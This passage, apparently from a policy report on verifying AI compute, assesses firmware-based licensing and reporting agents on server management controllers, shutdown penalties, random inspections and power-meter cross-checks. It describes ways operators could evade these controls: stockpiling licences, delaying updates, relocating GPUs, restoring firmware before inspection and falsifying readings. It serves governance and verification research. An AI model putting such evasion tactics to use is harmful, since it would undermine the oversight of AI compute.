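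The length of the licence then sets the longest installation delay, so weekly licences would cut it to a week at most. About half of the 56 percent of controllers that are vulnerable in the slow case would still be vulnerable, because their makers would not have released a fix.

For the same reason, the minimum version has to differ by model. If one maker releases a fix on 1 March and another on 1 June, a common deadline of 1 April would shut down the second maker's customers before they had a fix to install. But letting them keep running would leave them with a known flaw for two more months, and operators who want to evade the rules might choose slow suppliers for that reason.

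Shorter licences could also use up a chip's memory sooner. In Petrie's design, the chip could record used licences in spare bits of permanent memory, of which there may be only tens or hundreds. If each licence used one bit, 50 spare bits would last about a year with weekly licences and twelve years with quarterly ones. A chip also loses the rest of its current licence when it is switched off, unless it has secure memory to store the balance. Many firmware updates require switching the server off and on, so operators of chips without that memory would lose part of a licence each time, which gives them a reason to delay updates.

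Operators could also stockpile licences and use them to keep chips running after the regulator stops issuing more. Petrie suggests requiring attested proof that a chip has used its old licences before granting it new ones.

These designs are for AI chips, and moving them to the BMC would weaken them. A BMC could enforce a licence's expiry by refusing to power the server on, but a flaw in its firmware might let the operator skip the check unless separate hardware performed it. Even then, the restriction would apply to the server's power supply rather than to the GPUs, so an operator could avoid it by moving the GPUs to another server.

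### Wrongful shutdowns

Any system that can stop a server will sometimes do so wrongly, for example because the licence service is offline, a clock is wrong, or an update fails. Suppose that each server's licence renewal succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. For a training job that runs on 1,000 servers, the chance that at least one server fails at a given renewal is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 percent, and losing one server can halt the whole job. With weekly licences, wrongful stops would happen regularly.

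Designers have proposed milder penalties. In a licensing scheme from Kulp and colleagues at RAND, which Ansari summarises, a GPU with an expired licence drops to 1 percent of its normal performance. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticises existing proposals for all-or-nothing control and proposes circuitry that can slow a chip by degrees. Throttling would be an improvement for servers that work independently, such as those answering users' questions. It helps less in synchronised training, because one machine at 1 percent of its speed holds up all the others almost as badly as one that has stopped.

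A grace period would probably help more. The agent could report an overdue update for two weeks before anything happened. This would give an honest operator time to repair a fault or finish a run, but it would give an evasive operator the same two weeks. Petrie and Aarne also consider a fallback version that nobody can revoke and always lets the chip run at reduced speed. They warn that nobody could patch a flaw found later in that version without the user's cooperation.

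It may be better to leave the penalty out of the machine, so that a person can hear the operator's explanation before anything stops. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends caution with verification tools that can also enforce, and suggests that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. It also describes a licensing arrangement in which the other side can see every licence but cannot veto it. For chip owners who refuse an update, Petrie suggests consequences outside the chip, such as losing the warranty or losing favourable treatment when applying to buy more chips.

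A reporting agent would also fit US politics more easily than one that cuts power. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, says the bill's text rules out reading it as requiring a kill switch.

### Isolation, old models and inspection

An isolated management network costs money for equipment and staff, and it slows remote repairs. It also makes a governance agent harder to run, because a controller that outsiders cannot reach has no easy way to send reports or receive updates. Petrie and Aarne suggest using data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction, to deliver licences without any risk of information leaving. But attestation needs traffic in both directions, because the random number has to go in and the signature has to come out. An operator could pass both through a relay that permits only short messages in a fixed format, or staff could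 carry them on a storage device, which would be practical monthly but not hourly.

Some isolation also benefits the operator. Baker and colleagues suggest disconnecting their proposed separate monitoring devices from the internet in many cases, partly to stop the inspecting side from messaging many devices at once, which could help it carry out sabotage. But disconnection would also slow security fixes for those devices.

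A governing party could also exclude server models that no longer receive firmware. This lowers the share of vulnerable controllers only from 60 to 56 percent in the model's slow case, but from 23 to 14 percent in its fast case. The oldest machines therefore matter more in a better-maintained fleet. But an excluded server could still train AI models, so the operator would have to retire it or the governing party would have to monitor it by other means.

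*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI chips that cannot attest. They will stay in use for years after new chips can, leaving a large part of the world's computing capacity outside any hardware scheme. BMCs might be less of an obstacle. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a generation of AI chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor comes out. A maker that supported its BMC firmware for five or six years would therefore cover most of a server's time at the frontier. After support ended, the server could still do less demanding AI work for years without patches.

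Random inspection depends less on the controller than the other options do. An inspector picks servers at random, reads their flash chips with external equipment and compares the contents with the approved firmware. If an operator has altered 1 percent of its controllers, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered controller (1 − 0.99^300), whether the fleet has 10,000 servers or 100,000. If the operator has altered only 0.1 percent, the chance falls to 26 percent. Inspection is therefore likely to catch the large-scale tampering that would matter most for a big training run, but it can easily miss tampering on a few machines.

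The sums hold only if the operator cannot influence the sample or restore the firmware before the inspectors arrive, which is why Petrie wants unannounced inspections. The alteration must also be in flash, because a change that exists only in the controller's memory would disappear when the inspector disconnected the server. During the same visit, inspectors could look for missing GPUs by counting the chips and checking their identifiers, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests.

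Opening a server that is part of a training job stops the job. Operators would offer spare machines instead, but then the sample would no longer be random. As a compromise, inspectors could choose and seal the machines immediately, then examine them at the next scheduled maintenance. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable today but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Operators would also worry about letting outsiders near their models. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear arms control, where representatives of the inspected side accompany inspectors throughout.

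### Moving the agent to its own module

If the agent had its own hardware, the vendor's BMC firmware would matter much less. Some servers have a plug-in management module, called the Datacenter Secure Control Module, which a technician could replace with a version containing a separate chip for the agent. The chip's firmware could be small and publicly auditable, and every server maker could use the same design. If the firmware had one serious flaw every two years and fixes reached every module within 28 days, about 4 percent of modules would be vulnerable on average over time. However, a single flaw in the shared design would affect every module at once.

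Petrie and Aarne say this management module would be easier to modify than parts that the speed of AI work depends on, and would need less help from chip designers. They still consider the network card the most promising place for others to build a guarantee processor, because data passing between servers has to go through it. A management module is off that path, so even a secure one could sign a false power reading.

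Petrie and Aarne suggest that operators would tolerate extra costs of roughly 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances and 5 percent where regulation requires it. A management module might well fit within those limits because GPU servers are so expensive. But somebody would have to design it, manufacture it in large numbers and persuade every operator to install it, which would remove much of the advantage of using controllers already in place.

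At that point, devices outside the server may be the better investment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that taps a cluster's network traffic and records it for later checks. The September 2026 study of physical side channels tested a probe on 1,610 recordings of GPU activity, 680 of which came from attempts to disguise that activity. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues think that rules for data centres could become verifiable within a few years, given serious effort. One of their schemes combines narrow-purpose hardware in each data centre with a separate data centre that both sides have checked.

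These devices would need upkeep too. Baker and colleagues find the record of dedicated security devices lacking, although they expect such devices to be easier to secure than features built into AI chips. As an example of problems with built-in features, they cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Precise results might require a sensor or network tap for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices. One per rack would be much cheaper but would leave larger margins of error. Still, an external device is easier to replace than a flawed AI chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100 GPUs would cost about $120 billion.

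### What existing controllers could still offer

The main argument for using today's BMCs is that new hardware, such as the thousands of small security circuits per AI chip proposed in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), would take years to arrive. Petrie estimated that firmware-based licensing for AI chips would take about three months for a first demonstration and six for a more robust version. A BMC agent that only reported power use should be simpler, although each server maker would have to adapt it.

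CNAS favours a staged approach, in which early firmware versions serve as an extra precaution while companies develop stronger hardware. Advocates of location checks for AI chips make a similar argument. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* finds that a software-only check, which times a chip's replies to nearby servers, is feasible and fairly cheap. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that even an insecure check could help investigators by flagging suspicious activity early. Neither recommends putting anything on a BMC, but the same reasoning applies there. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes a sensible test for any such mechanism, whether it makes evasion substantially harder than having no mechanism.

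There is some evidence that simple readings can help detect AI training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) trained a classifier on more than 1,400 GPU records from 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, and 59 non-training workloads. The best method was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees and could probably run even on a BMC's modest processor. The study used readings available to software on the server, so somebody would first have to test whether the coarser readings that reach a BMC are good enough.

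Power readings alone are weak evidence of AI training. According to Ansari, they cannot distinguish it from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and nobody has published an error rate for detecting training this way. They are more useful for checking an operator's account of its servers. If 1,000 controllers report a total of 8 megawatts and the building's electricity meter shows 12, cooling and other equipment might explain 2 of the 4 missing megawatts, but the operator would have to explain the other 2. The meter does not run BMC firmware, so the comparison remains useful even when many controllers are out of date. To hide a large cluster, an operator would have to falsify the controllers' reports and the meter reading by matching amounts, or find a separate source of electricity.
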